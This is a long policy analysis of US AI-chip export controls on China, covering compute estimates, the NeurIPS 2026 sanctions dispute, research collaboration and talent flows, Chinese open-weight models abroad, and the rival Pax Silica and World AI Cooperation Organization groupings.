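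These statements call for some caution, because a developer explaining a weak result may prefer to blame US export controls, while one talking to investors has reason to say it has enough chips. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors in August 2025 that the company had enough chips for training. Three months later, Tencent said it would spend less than planned that year because the supply of AI chips was limited. DeepSeek's admission is more convincing, because it appears in a technical report and makes the company's product look worse.

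### What would China have had without the controls?

China's share of the supercomputers in Pilz and colleagues' data fell from about 40% at the start of 2022 to 15% in March 2025. The timing fits the controls well, but Pilz and colleagues are unsure whether the earlier rise to 40% was real, because they could find so few machines. American companies also began to spend heavily on data centres after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, a month after the first controls, so China's share would have fallen even if its purchases had stayed level.

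Another approach is to project old sales forward. Nvidia supplied about 90% of China's AI compute before the controls, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. In 2023 the company said China and the other restricted destinations brought in 20–25% of its data centre revenue. If Chinese companies had kept buying a fifth of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide by the end of 2025, they would have 4 million. They have about 1.8 million inside China, and 2.8 million including rented chips. On this assumption, China has less than half the compute it would have had at home, and its developers have nearly a third less than they could have used.

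Four million is probably close to the most that China would have bought. Alibaba, one of the biggest Chinese buyers, announced in February 2025 that it would spend 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years. The largest American technology companies spent around $400 billion on capital investment in 2025 alone. At that rate of spending, Chinese companies would have fallen behind even with unrestricted access to Nvidia's chips. The controls may explain some of the difference in spending, though, since a company has little reason to budget for chips it cannot buy.

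#### Beijing's share of the blame

Since July 2025, China's access to computing power has also depended heavily on its own decisions. Washington was ready to license the H20 and later the H200, but Beijing discouraged or blocked most of the purchases. Chinese officials want to reduce the country's dependence on American technology, and Huawei needs customers to improve its chips. The 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong have about two-thirds as much computing power as all the chips Huawei will produce in 2026, so the policy deprives China of a large amount of computing power.

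The controls still influenced Beijing's decision to keep out chips that Washington has licensed. After Washington's reversals over the H20 and Lutnick's remark about getting Chinese developers addicted, Beijing could reasonably doubt that the supply would last. American policy is therefore partly responsible for the refusal, but Chinese officials can hardly blame Washington for their lack of these chips.

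The effect of the controls is much clearer in manufacturing. Beijing wants Huawei and SMIC to make as many chips as possible, and has spent heavily to help them. They still lack advanced chip-printing machines and high-bandwidth memory, which the controls stop them from buying. China might have struggled to develop its own versions anyway, but without the controls it could have bought both from abroad.

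#### Did scarcity make Chinese developers more efficient?

Many commentators credited the controls with DeepSeek's success. The company said it trained V3 on 2,048 H800s for under $6 million at rental prices, not counting earlier research and experiments. Because BIS had limited the speed of connections between chips, DeepSeek's engineers wrote software that set aside part of each chip to manage communication.

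It is harder to show that scarcity made Chinese research more efficient overall. American developers have also cut their costs quickly, because anyone who halves the compute needed for training can train a bigger model with the same chips. Some of DeepSeek's methods, such as using only a fraction of a model's parameters at a time, came from earlier work at Google and elsewhere. Finding such methods also takes many experiments, which need compute, so a shortage gives engineers more reason to save compute but makes it harder to learn how.

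DeepSeek also published its methods, so laboratories with far more chips could adopt them. An efficiency gain that everyone shares may help a small laboratory enter the field but does little to help it catch up with the leaders.

#### What economists have measured

Economists have better evidence about the companies that export controls affect than about countries' computing power. In *Securing Technological Leadership?* (2024), Matteo Crosignani, Lina Han and colleagues studied American suppliers whose Chinese customers had become subject to export controls. These suppliers became more likely to end relations with Chinese customers, including some that the controls did not cover. Together they lost about $130 billion in stock market value, and their profits and employment fell. The study found no sign that they replaced the lost customers with new ones in the United States or allied countries.

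This suggests that controls spread beyond their targets, because suppliers would rather drop a customer than risk a mistake. But the study compares companies, and no comparable country kept its access to chips, so the same comparison can't be made for China as a whole. The US also changed its rules almost every year, while China added restrictions and demand for AI rose sharply. These influences are very hard to separate statistically for a single country, so estimates of the total effect depend on assumptions like the one-fifth share above.

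The remote-access rule may soon be a better test, because it threatens the supply Chinese developers have relied on most. If BIS refused every licence once the grace period ends in February 2027, they would lose up to a million H100-equivalents. Beijing could replace more than half of that by letting in the chips waiting in Hong Kong.

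## Have the controls split AI research itself?

Joint papers by American and Chinese AI researchers peaked in about 2019, three years before the first chip controls. Since then, sanctions lists and visa rules have disrupted contact between them more visibly than the chip controls have. The chip controls don't stop scientists from writing papers together or presenting them abroad, but other American rules and some Chinese ones can.

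### Chips, lists and visas

People often call all American restrictions on Chinese technology "sanctions". This lumps together measures from several departments that do very different things to research.

| Measure | Department in charge | What it stops | Effect on a joint paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip controls | Commerce | Exports of advanced chips and large rentals of them | None directly, but they may limit the experiments |
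| Entity List | Commerce | Sending listed organisations American goods or technology without a licence | None, if the work falls under the published-research exclusion |
| List of Chinese military-industrial companies | Treasury | Buying the companies' shares | None |
| Specially Designated Nationals (SDN) list | Treasury | Nearly all business, including services | May rule it out |
| Visa rules | State, Homeland Security | Entry of some students and researchers | Authors may be unable to meet or change jobs |

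The SDN list is by far the strictest of the three. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) keeps it and freezes the American assets of everyone on it. Huawei is on the other two lists but not this one. Americans may not buy its shares, and they need a licence to send it controlled chips, but they may review its research papers. In March 2026 the organisers of the field's biggest conference confused these lists.

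### Five days in March

A foundation in San Diego runs the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS). The Wire China, a news magazine, cites an analysis in which China overtook the United States in papers presented at NeurIPS in 2025 and Tsinghua University replaced Google as the top contributor.

On 23 March, NeurIPS released the handbook for its 2026 conference. According to Caixin's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance, Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026), this was the first time NeurIPS had explicitly tied submissions to US sanctions. NeurIPS said it could not provide "services", such as peer review and publication, to people representing sanctioned organisations. It linked to an OFAC search tool that covers several lists of those organisations.

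The China Computer Federation (CCF) responded on Wednesday by urging Chinese computer scientists to stop reviewing for NeurIPS and submitting papers to it. It also threatened to drop the conference from its directory of recommended venues if NeurIPS did not correct the mistake promptly. The threat was serious because Chinese universities use the directory when they decide on promotions.

On Thursday the China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), the national federation of scientific societies, said that the rule "introduces political hegemony into academic exchanges" (Tang (2026), in *China Science Body Condemns NeurIPS Over Alleged Politicization*). By then, two Tencent researchers had turned down senior roles at the conference, according to Caixin. Some researchers outside China also objected. Tan Zhi Xuan, a computer scientist at the National University of Singapore with no link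 to a listed institution, said she would not review any papers.

CAST went further on Friday 27 March. *中国科协、中国计算机学会发布声明!* (詹, 2026) reproduces its statement and the CCF's. CAST stopped accepting applications for grants to attend NeurIPS 2026 and offered the money for Chinese conferences, or for foreign ones that respected Chinese scholars. It also refused to count NeurIPS 2026 papers when scientists applied to its programmes. But it would still recognise any influence that a Chinese society attributed to such a paper.

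Soon afterwards, NeurIPS apologised and narrowed the rule to the SDN list, as Baptista reported for Reuters. NeurIPS (2026) blamed "miscommunication between the NeurIPS Foundation and our legal team" for a link that covered far more restrictions than the conference had to follow. That is believable, because a conference has little to gain from driving away researchers from the country that sends it the most papers.

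### What American law required

NeurIPS's corrected policy, *Institutional Eligibility*, says that US law forbids the foundation from reviewing, editing or publishing work by anyone on the SDN list or affiliated with someone on it. The foundation accepts papers from institutions that the government classes as "Non-SDN". Wired's *AI Research Is Getting Harder to Separate From Geopolitics* confirms that the United States limits business with the other companies in the database but has no rules on publishing their research. The policy's first wording therefore went well beyond the law.

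Even the narrower rule may be stricter than necessary. In 1988 Congress barred presidents from using sanctions to block trade in publications. The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology* reports that OFAC once told journals to get permission before editing papers from embargoed countries such as Iran, then reversed itself in 2004. According to Caixin, ordinary peer review and copy-editing became acceptable, while substantial rewriting could still count as a prohibited service. But the 2004 decision concerned authors in embargoed countries, so a cautious lawyer could still advise against reviewing for an organisation on the SDN list. Yasser Roudi, a physicist at King's College London, told The Transmitter that NeurIPS could at least have said whether it had asked OFAC for an exemption.

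Holding the conference in Australia made no difference, because the foundation itself is American. Some researchers suggested moving it to another country.

### How many institutions the first wording caught

Tang gives a figure of about 873 Chinese entities, but describes it as the number on the SDN list. If that is right, the correction did not help them, because NeurIPS still excludes organisations on that list. The Wire China says the database included dozens of Chinese entities, including telecoms companies and the AI companies Megvii and CloudWalk. This fits the Treasury's list of military-industrial companies, which also includes Huawei, SMIC and SenseTime.

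The mistake itself thus probably shut out dozens of organisations for four days. Wired also names Tencent, but Tencent is on a Pentagon list, not on either Treasury list, so the first wording may not have applied to it. Caixin found no Chinese universities on the SDN list, so most Chinese academics could have submitted papers even under the first wording, unless they had a co-author at a listed company.

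### Did the boycott last?

CAST did not relent after the apology, according to The Wire China. The CCF had made its threat conditional, and NeurIPS had met the condition. Authors then had nearly six weeks to decide before the 6 May paper deadline listed in Shanghai Jiao Tong University's *CCF推荐的国际学术会议 (软件工程 + 人工智能)*. One Chinese scientist told The Wire China that many colleagues would stay away for fear of seeming "politically incorrect" at home. Another was still undecided, partly because his co-authors worked in different places and had different priorities.

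The NeurIPS conference in December was the largest yet. Sokolov and Kogan (2026), in *NeurIPS 2026*, count 7,896 main-track papers and about 35,000 attendees. NeurIPS accepted 5,823 papers in 2025, so the total rose by at least 35.6%. NeurIPS (2026) received 477 workshop proposals, which it called a significant increase.

These counts aren't broken down by country, but they make a complete boycott very unlikely. About 41% of authors in 2025 worked in China. If China's share of papers was similar and everyone there had stayed away, the rest of the world would have had to more than double its papers in a single year. A partial boycott could still be hidden in the total. The organisers also had three venues to fill, one more than in 2025, so they may have accepted papers they would otherwise have rejected.

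Chinese researchers were prominent. Liu Tieyan, who heads the Zhongguancun Academy in Beijing, became the first scholar at a mainland Chinese university or institute to give an invited talk at the main venue, according to NetEase's *NeurIPS 2026 首度跨三洲办会！刘铁岩成国内高校院所特邀演讲第一人* (2026). A tutorial chair came from Peking University, and a datasets track chair came from Ant Group. Researchers at the Shenzhen Research Institute of Big Data and the University of Southern California wrote one of the runners-up for best paper.

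Submissions to another AI conference, IJCAI, suggest that official disapproval has limited effect. The CCF had downgraded IJCAI from its A rank to B. Chinese researchers still sent it more than 4,000 papers in 2026, over 60% of all submissions, according to Leiphone's *IJCAI 2026 复盘局*. Leiphone concludes that the rankings may influence Chinese researchers less than people think. However, some researchers may have submitted before hearing of the downgrade, and a lower rank is a milder signal than a call to boycott.

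### Sixteen societies against "academic barriers"

In April 2026, 16 Chinese scientific societies in fields such as automation, electronics and computer science, all members of CAST, issued a joint statement on the governance of AI. In the text, which CoinGeek quotes from Xinhua, they oppose "technological hegemony, academic barriers" and exclusive "small circles". The societies wanted AI to improve human welfare and all countries to take part equally in research and governance. They warned that concentrated control over the technology would be unfair.

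Most of this repeats China's 2023 initiative, but the objection to "academic barriers" is closer to scientists' own concerns. That objection describes the first NeurIPS rule well but fits the chip controls less well, since they restrict equipment rather than publication.

It also fits CAST's actions. By April a Huawei researcher could submit a paper to NeurIPS again, but CAST would not count that paper or pay for the trip. CAST would presumably call this a countermeasure, as the Chinese government calls its export restrictions. But it mainly affected Chinese scientists, and it outlasted the rule that provoked it.

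### Papers written together

Marina Zhang of the University of Technology Sydney analysed 1.4 million publications from the past 25 years in the Web of Science, a database of academic journals and conference papers. She found that AI collaboration between China and the United States peaked in 2019 and that their share of joint publications has since declined. She told The Wire China that researchers are increasingly clustering around one country or the other.

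The chip controls cannot have started a decline that began in 2019, because the first controls came in October 2022. In 2018, the first Trump administration had launched the China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage that ended up mainly targeting scholars of Chinese heritage. The Justice Department closed it in February 2022. From 2020, the pandemic kept many researchers at home, which may also have reduced new partnerships. Even before the peak, in January 2019, Caixin reported on a study that found China's AI researchers "relatively isolated".

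The joint share may have fallen partly because Chinese scientists are publishing more papers overall. Scott Delman of the Association for Computing Machinery, a large publisher of computer science, says that authors in China led 40% of its 40,000 articles in 2025, twice their share in 2020. If their total output grows while the number of papers they write with American colleagues stays level, the joint share falls even though they work together as much as before.

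Ren Mengye of New York University sees a real loss of contact between researchers in the United States and China. He told The Wire China that he knows of "very few, if any" collaborations between the two countries, and that colleagues worry about even giving a talk at a Chinese university. A professor at an American public university does only work that he can publish freely, but is still careful in dealing with people in China. "Everyone tends to overreact in order to be on the safe side," he said. American suppliers were similarly cautious when they dropped Chinese customers the export controls did not cover. The chip controls may add to this caution without forbidding any of the research, but the effect would be hard to detect in publication data because people were already cautious in 2019.

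#### An upper limit from one conference

Figures from ICML, another of the three big machine learning conferences, allow a rough check. Its deadline was 28 January 2026, so the NeurIPS dispute had no effect on its papers. NetEase's *ICML 2026全景报告* (2026) reports that 2,446 of the 6,341 papers had first authors in China and 1,675 had first authors in the United States. China led for the first time. The United States still had more first authors among the papers the organisers chose as highlights, with 172 to China's 154.

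Of the papers with any Chinese participation, 84.4% had a first author at a Chinese institution; the equivalent figure for the United States was 69.3%. That leaves about 450 papers with a Chinese participant but a first author outside China, and about 740 with an American participant but a first author outside the United States. Every joint US–Chinese paper must belong to at least one of those groups, so there were at most about 1,190, or 19% of the conference's papers. The true number is lower, because many papers in the two groups paired China or the United States with a third country such as Britain or Singapore.

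International cooperation in general is still common. Caixin's *AI论文跨机构合作占比六成 国际跨机构合作占29.9%* (2026) reports on a Singaporean study of 118,000 AI papers from early 2025 to early 2026, of which 29.9% had authors at institutions in more than one country. If American and Chinese researchers are working together less, both may have found partners in other countries.

#### Citations

Researchers can also learn from people they never work with, and citations would show whether they do. To show a split, a study would have to track how often American and Chinese researchers cite each other's papers, from before 2019 to the present. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index ranks China first in the world for citations of AI research, according to CoinGeek, but that ranking does not track citations between the two countries, and a country can top it because its own researchers cite one another.

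### Where researchers work

The Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* (Damien Ma and Binyi Yang, September 2026) provides the best evidence on the movement of researchers. It compares NeurIPS authors in 2022 and 2025, using a sample of more than 10,000 of the 25,677 authors for the later year, and classifies them by the country where they took their first degree.

| | 2022 | 2025 |
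|---|---|---|
| Authors working in the United States | 46% | 34% |
| Authors working in China | 27% | 41% |
| Authors with Chinese first degrees who work in China | 57% | 69% |
| Authors with Chinese degrees in the US for each author with an American degree in China | 46 | 30 |

These changes do coincide with the chip controls of October 2022, since researchers had already written their papers for that year's conference. But more Chinese researchers stayed in China. If they had felt held back mainly by a lack of chips, more of them should have left for countries that had plenty. Ma and Yang suggest that more stayed because China's growing AI industry offers more jobs and because American visas have become harder to get, particularly since a 2020 order barred some graduate students and researchers with links to China's military.

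The order came more than two years before the controls, and the drift towards China also began before them. The think tank MacroPolo, which began this series of studies, found this drift between 2019 and 2022. The controls may later have contributed indirectly, if they encouraged China to spend more on its own AI industry and so created some of the jobs.

The United States still attracts far more researchers than it loses, with a net gain of 2,145 people in the 2025 sample, while China had a net loss of 1,729. Among authors working in the United States, the share whose first degree was from China rose by four percentage points. Many of them probably arrived years ago, since the professor at the public university now finds it "very hard" to get any applicants from Tsinghua or Peking University.

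The NeurIPS dispute may complicate the next edition of this study. If some researchers in China boycotted the 2026 conference, the figures would make it look as though talent had left the country.

#### Visas for conferences

Chinese scientists have trouble getting visas for other countries too. IJCAI, which met in Bremen in August 2026, had 669 registrations from China, slightly more than from Germany, but Leiphone's reporter saw far fewer Chinese participants there. An Bo, a senior organiser, said that many had stayed away largely because German visa officers in Guangzhou had refused their applications. The conference moves to Kyoto in 2027, and the organisers are considering programme changes to help more Chinese researchers take part.

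NeurIPS spread its 2026 conference across Sydney, Paris and Atlanta, partly to make it easier to attend. Each accepted paper came with one guaranteed place, and the presenting author could state a preferred city (NeurIPS, 2026). A Chinese researcher who could not get an American visa could therefore ask for Sydney or Paris, although NeurIPS did not guarantee everyone their first choice.

### Do scarce chips change what academics study?

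Universities everywhere have much less compute than companies. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) found that purely academic teams had become rarer in the fields that need the most compute, especially large general-purpose models, and that academics were relying more on pre-trained models released by companies. These findings describe universities in general, including American ones that can buy any chip they can afford, so export controls are not the main cause. Compute is scarce enough that Nebius, the cloud company behind Sokolov and Kogan's article, awards it as a prize for papers it selects.

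Chinese researchers at ICML lean towards computer vision, which usually requires training models, although the controls and small budgets might be expected to push Chinese academics towards topics that need few chips. NetEase describes learning theory, which needs hardly any compute, as a particular strength of American researchers, at 6.3% of their papers. This comparison is only weak evidence about the controls, because the two countries had different research traditions long before 2022. A better test would follow the same Chinese research groups from before the controls to after them, and compare those that depended on imported chips with those that did not.

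### Chinese models in Western research

Open-weight models let researchers build on each other's work without meeting or writing a paper together. Delip Rao of the University of Pennsylvania told The Wire China that DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen had changed how people in the field work, much as Chinese developers had earlier built on ideas from the West.

For example, NeurIPS (2026) gave one of its best-paper awards to an Nvidia team for Nemotron-Cascade, a method of training a model to reason in one subject after another. According to NetEase's *刚刚，NeurIPS 2026最佳论文出炉！* (2026), the team first trained its model on answers from DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model. After further training, Nvidia's 14-billion-parameter model beat DeepSeek-R1 on three versions of a programming test. Nvidia also published its training recipe, so DeepSeek can now learn from it in turn.

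A single prize-winning paper cannot show how common it is for Western researchers to use Chinese models. An annual count of the models they use would show whether the practice is growing. Any growth would have to be recent, because Chinese companies released few leading open-weight models before 2023. It would also mean that one form of exchange had increased while the chip controls were in force.

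## Are separate technology blocs forming?

Chips and the software that runs on them are splitting into a large American-led supply and a much smaller Chinese one. AI models are splitting less cleanly, because American companies and some US partners build on Chinese models. The United States and China have each founded an international AI group, but neither group controls what its members buy.

A technology bloc is a group of countries that share chips, software, models and rules with each other more than with outsiders. A single self-sufficient country is therefore not a bloc. A signed declaration is weak evidence of a bloc if the government that signed it keeps buying from the other side. The technology that companies and laboratories use, and how hard it would be for them to switch, are better evidence.

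### Chips

Inside China the separation is well under way, at least in the public sector. Reuters reported in November 2025 that the government had told state-funded data centres to use only Chinese AI chips, and to remove foreign chips from projects less than 30% complete. Private companies have been less willing to give up Nvidia's chips, which is why they rent so many of them abroad.

Huawei had sold very few AI chips outside China by the middle of 2025. On 19 May that year, a Malaysian deputy minister, Teo Nie Ching, announced that Malaysia would install 3,000 of Huawei's Ascend chips by 2026, becoming the first country outside China to use them on a national scale. Her office withdrew the statement the next day. In July, Bloomberg reported that Huawei had offered small numbers of an older Ascend chip to buyers in the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Thailand, but had not closed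 a deal. Huawei has little to export because it makes far fewer chips than Nvidia and has many customers at home.

American rules discourage foreign buyers too. Six days before Teo's announcement, BIS had warned that using Ascend chips "anywhere in the world" would break US export controls. It argued that Huawei had probably designed or made the chips with American technology and without the necessary licence, so anyone who dealt in them was handling illegal goods. BIS soon softened the wording to a warning about risk. China's commerce ministry replied that anyone who helped to enforce the American position might break Chinese law. In principle, a data centre in Kuala Lumpur could thus get into trouble with one government or the other whether or not it installed Ascend chips.

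China has a separate chip supply but, on this evidence, hardly a chip bloc, because almost nobody else has joined it. That could change if Huawei ever makes more chips than Chinese customers want.

### CUDA and its Chinese rival

Most AI researchers never write code for a particular chip. They use PyTorch, a free programming framework that Meta developed, which runs small programs called kernels to carry out each step of the arithmetic. Engineers write the kernels for Nvidia's chips with CUDA and those for Huawei's Ascend chips with CANN, Huawei's equivalent. A model's parameters are numbers, so they can move from one kind of chip to the other, but someone has to rewrite the kernels.

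Switching from Nvidia's chips to Huawei's is easier for inference than for training. Inference requires kernels that run data through the finished model. Training also requires kernels that work out how to adjust every parameter, and others that pass results between thousands of chips for weeks without a serious fault. So developers can train a model on Nvidia's chips and serve it to customers on Huawei's.

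Running DeepSeek's models on Huawei's Ascend chips can take some work. DeepSeek released V3 in an 8-bit number format that the Ascend chips of the time did not support, so users had to convert it. One option was a 16-bit format, which raised the memory needed for the model's 671 billion parameters from about 0.7 to 1.3 terabytes. V3.2-Exp, released in September 2025, was easier to run on Chinese chips. Huawei and Cambricon supported it from the first day, and DeepSeek published its new kernels both in Nvidia's CUDA and in TileLang, a language whose code engineers can adapt to several makes of chip.

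A few Chinese developers have also trained large models on domestic chips. Huawei reported in April 2025 that it had used 8,192 of its Ascend chips to train Pangu Ultra, a model with 135 billion parameters, on 13.2 trillion tokens of text. All the parameters are active for each token, so the usual rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token gives a total of about 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations. DeepSeek-V3 took less than a third as many. In January 2026 Z.ai said it had trained GLM-Image, an image generator, on Ascend chips from start to finish.

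Large training runs on Huawei's chips are therefore possible, at least for Huawei's own engineers. DeepSeek could not complete one even with Huawei engineers on site to help. Pangu Ultra's run was also only about a fiftieth the size of Grok 4's.

The software is less divided than the chips because both sides share so much of it. Huawei joined the foundation that runs PyTorch in 2023, and in August 2025 it promised to make CANN open source. A Chinese student who learns PyTorch on Ascend chips can use most of that knowledge in California. Leaving CUDA mostly takes engineers' time, and it should take less as AI models get better at writing kernels. But a company with access to Nvidia's chips still has little reason to switch.

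### Chinese models abroad

Chinese models have spread much further than Chinese chips. Researchers at MIT and Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, found that models from Chinese developers made up 17.1% of downloads there in the year to August 2025, just ahead of American ones at 15.8%. Downloads are a rough measure, since automated systems fetch the same model repeatedly. OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many companies' models, measured use more directly. Chinese open-weight models handled about 13% of its traffic in an average week over the year to November 2025, and nearly 30% in some weeks, up from about 1% in late 2024. However, OpenRouter's customers are not typical, because they like to try different models.

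Some well-known American companies use Chinese models. Brian Chesky, Airbnb's chief executive, said in October 2025 that the company relied heavily on Alibaba's Qwen for customer service because it was good, fast and cheap. In March 2026 Cursor, which makes tools for programmers, acknowledged that it had built its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Neither company has left an American bloc, since Cursor did its further training on American hardware and Airbnb also uses models from American laboratories.

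Governments also use both American and Chinese technology. Singapore is a founding signatory of Pax Silica, the American-led supply chain group. Its national AI programme adapts existing models to South-East Asian languages, and in November 2025 it released a version based on Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba, after earlier ones based on models from Meta and Google.

Other evidence does suggest a division into camps. Microsoft estimated in January 2026 that DeepSeek had 56% of the market in Belarus, 49% in Cuba and 43% in Russia, far more than in Western countries. People in those countries have trouble getting the leading American services. China blocks ChatGPT, and OpenAI has blocked Chinese developers since July 2024. Anthropic went further in September 2025 and stopped serving companies majority-owned by Chinese companies, wherever they are based. Australia, Taiwan and several other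 governments have banned DeepSeek from official devices.

Nearly all these barriers apply to services that a company runs on its own computers, including DeepSeek's app. Model weights are easy to copy across borders, so a bank in Sydney can run a Chinese model on its own servers without sending data to China.

This openness may not last. In a July 2026 discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise, experts saw Chinese developers moving towards a "hybrid" approach under commercial pressure, in which they release their models in stages. A company that has downloaded a model can keep it but has no guarantee of getting the next one.

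### Anthropic's withdrawn models

Foreign users of American AI can lose access to it quickly. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company had to disable access for "any foreign national, whether inside the US or outside", according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint*. Anthropic said officials feared that someone might compromise the models and misuse them. The models became available again on 1 July.

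The chip controls distinguish between countries and between owners, but this order distinguished only between Americans and everyone else. British engineers in London and San Francisco lost access, as did Chinese engineers in Shanghai. The order went well beyond the AI Diffusion Rule's control on model weights, which covered exports of the trained parameters but left users free to query a model.

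The second Pax Silica summit, where 35 governments issued their joint statement on AI, took place in Washington while the order was in force. Jacob Helberg, the State Department official who runs the initiative, told attendees that "governments should not approach AI primarily through the lens of restriction". Helberg did not answer The National's questions about Anthropic, but said the government had been careful with the release of the most advanced models so that friends and partners would not be attacked. Another State Department representative said Washington could protect sensitive technology and still make American products dominant.

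Many Pax Silica signatories seem to have reacted by seeking assurance that they would keep their access to American frontier models, according to the experts in Tanner and colleagues' summary. The experts also said that several companies were turning to Chinese models where American ones were less accessible or affordable, or were combining the two. The experts were anonymous and gave no numbers, so this is weak evidence about how many companies switched or whether the June order was the reason. Cameron Kerry, one of the summary's co-authors, wrote on the day the models became available again that the embargo "scorches" the administration's hopes of exporting American AI.

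No government is known to have left Pax Silica over it, and ten partners joined at the June summit while the models were still unavailable. A government that wants Nvidia's chips has reason to stay close to Washington even if it no longer trusts Washington to keep a particular model available. The more practical precaution is to keep a second model ready. An open-weight model is the obvious choice because no one can switch it off remotely, and many of the best are Chinese.

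That precaution covers only the model. A company outside China that replaces Fable 5 with Kimi will probably run Kimi on Nvidia's chips, so it will still depend on American suppliers.

### Data centres

Data centres have so far connected the two sides more than separated them. Tencent's $1.2 billion contract is for American chips held by a company in Japan, another founding signatory of Pax Silica. Oracle and ByteDance work together in Johor. Alibaba runs data centres in Singapore, Japan and Germany, and Microsoft and Amazon have long offered cloud services in China through local partners.

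The remote-access rule threatens this arrangement more than any earlier control. It gives an operator in Malaysia a reason to choose between American chips and a large Chinese customer base. An operator that wants both could apply for a licence, or put its Chinese tenants in a separate building with chips too weak to require a licence. If many operators chose separate buildings, South-East Asia would have two kinds of data centre. The grace period for existing customers runs until February, so it is too early to know whether they will.

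### Pax Silica and the Shanghai organisation

Pax Silica had seven signatories at its launch in December 2025 and 24 after the June summit. Italy signed at the end of July, and ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026) counts 25 signatories by August. China's World AI Cooperation Organization started with 29 founders. Eight more countries signed its agreement on 30 and 31 July: Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan, Vietnam, Georgia, Tanzania and Dominica (Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026)). By 9 November a foreign ministry spokesperson put the number of founding members at 38 (Xinhua).

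*Pax Silica and WAICO may herald new era of bloc politics* (2026), an August article from the Indian news agency IANS, warned of "parallel digital worlds", one anchored in Washington and the other in Beijing. However, the two groups are not really counterparts. Pax Silica's members, which include the home countries of Nvidia, ASML, Samsung and SK Hynix, make most of what goes into an AI chip. Taiwan has endorsed the group's principles without signing. Shanghai-based WAICO has many more developing countries and very little AI industry outside China. Of its original 29 founders, only China, Malaysia, Brazil and Russia appear in the top 30 of a British index of AI capacity, and the last three rank 24th, 25th and 29th (Starr, *Five Asean countries join China-led AI group*, 2026).

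Members have different reasons for joining the Shanghai organisation. An Indonesian deputy minister spoke of "equitable technology transfer", while Russia's deputy prime minister, Dmitry Grigorenko, hoped to promote Russian AI abroad. A Chinese institute expects the organisation to coordinate rules on the risks of large models and to finance training and computing infrastructure in developing countries, according to *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai*. Funding for computing infrastructure would give members something to share, but the foreign ministry's account of the founding agreement does not mention it. China was the first member to ratify the agreement, in November, and the ministry was still talking about getting the organisation started.

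The experts summarised by Tanner and colleagues thought the World AI Cooperation Organization was more about appearances than clear commitments, and that China had helped other countries more through its open models. They also said it had no Western members and few African ones. The criticism about African membership is unfair, because ten of the 29 founders are African (TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026)).

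Several of the same experts also questioned what Pax Silica had to offer without a public plan. The State Department announced in March that it intended to put $250 million into a Pax Silica fund, about a fifth of the value of Tencent's contract in Japan. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) could not establish how much of that Congress had approved or the department had spent. The most concrete project is a cargo-checking system that would start in Panama. It would verify shipments cryptographically, use AI to flag risky ones and speed trusted companies' goods through customs. The department spoke of up to $50 million for it, but the public funding notice lists the programme's total as $0.

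A smaller group inside Pax Silica may be becoming more like a bloc. On 15 November the first ten members signed a further declaration in San Francisco, agreeing to coordinate the protection of AI technologies and infrastructure. *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) describes it as an effort against unauthorised transfers and misuse. The signatories proposed five working groups, including one on technology security. *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (Science and Technology Daily, 2026), a commentary in a Chinese state newspaper, called them an "exclusive small circle" that was blockading the AI supply chain. The signatories have not yet agreed to block anything together, but the charge would be much stronger if the security working group produced common export rules.

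One of the ten was Singapore, which BIS put on its list of five countries the next day.

### Countries with ties to both sides

Kazakhstan is the only country on both membership lists, based on the 37 founders of the Shanghai organisation that have been named. That count includes the eight later signatories and is one short of the ministry's total. Kazakh minister Zhaslan Madiyev dealt with both sides within about three weeks. The Government of Kazakhstan's *Kazakhstan Joins the AI Opportunity Partnership* says he signed the partnership's statement in Washington, and China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs lists him among the signatories in Shanghai. The Kazakh announcement does not mention the separate Pax Silica Declaration, but Starr and The National both list Kazakhstan as a member of that group.

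The other overlaps are looser. India and the United Arab Emirates belong to both Pax Silica and BRICS, which has its own statement on AI. The Chinese ministry's announcement lists Indonesia, but not Brazil, among the founders of the Shanghai organisation. Forum Macao's *Brazil and China among founding members of international organisation for AI co-operation* (2026) confirms Brazil's membership. The forum links China with Portuguese-speaking countries, so it is a reasonably good authority. Starr's list has only 28 founders because it leaves out Pakistan, which the ministry includes.

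| Country | Pax Silica | World AI Cooperation Organization | BRICS | Do most buyers need a US licence for advanced AI chips? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kazakhstan | Yes | Founder | Partner | Yes |
| India | Yes | Not a known founder | Member | No |
| United Arab Emirates | Yes | Not a known founder | Member | Yes |
| Singapore | Yes | Invited, undecided in September | No | Yes, since November 2026 |
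| Indonesia | No | Founder | Member | Yes, since November 2026 |
| Malaysia | No | Founder | Partner | Yes, since November 2026 |
| Brazil | No | Founder | Member | Yes, since November 2026 |

BIS says it imposed the new licence requirements on Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand because of the risk that chips will be diverted to China. The choice of countries supports this explanation over the alternative that Brazil, Indonesia and Malaysia are being punished for joining the Shanghai organisation. Singapore joined Pax Silica and faces the same requirements, Thailand belongs to neither group, and most of the Shanghai organisation's other founders are not on the list. The US government grants access to chips according to how far it trusts a country's controls and companies, and membership of Pax Silica has mattered less than one might expect. This weakens the case that Pax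 Silica is a bloc, since a member would normally hope for easier access than an outsider.

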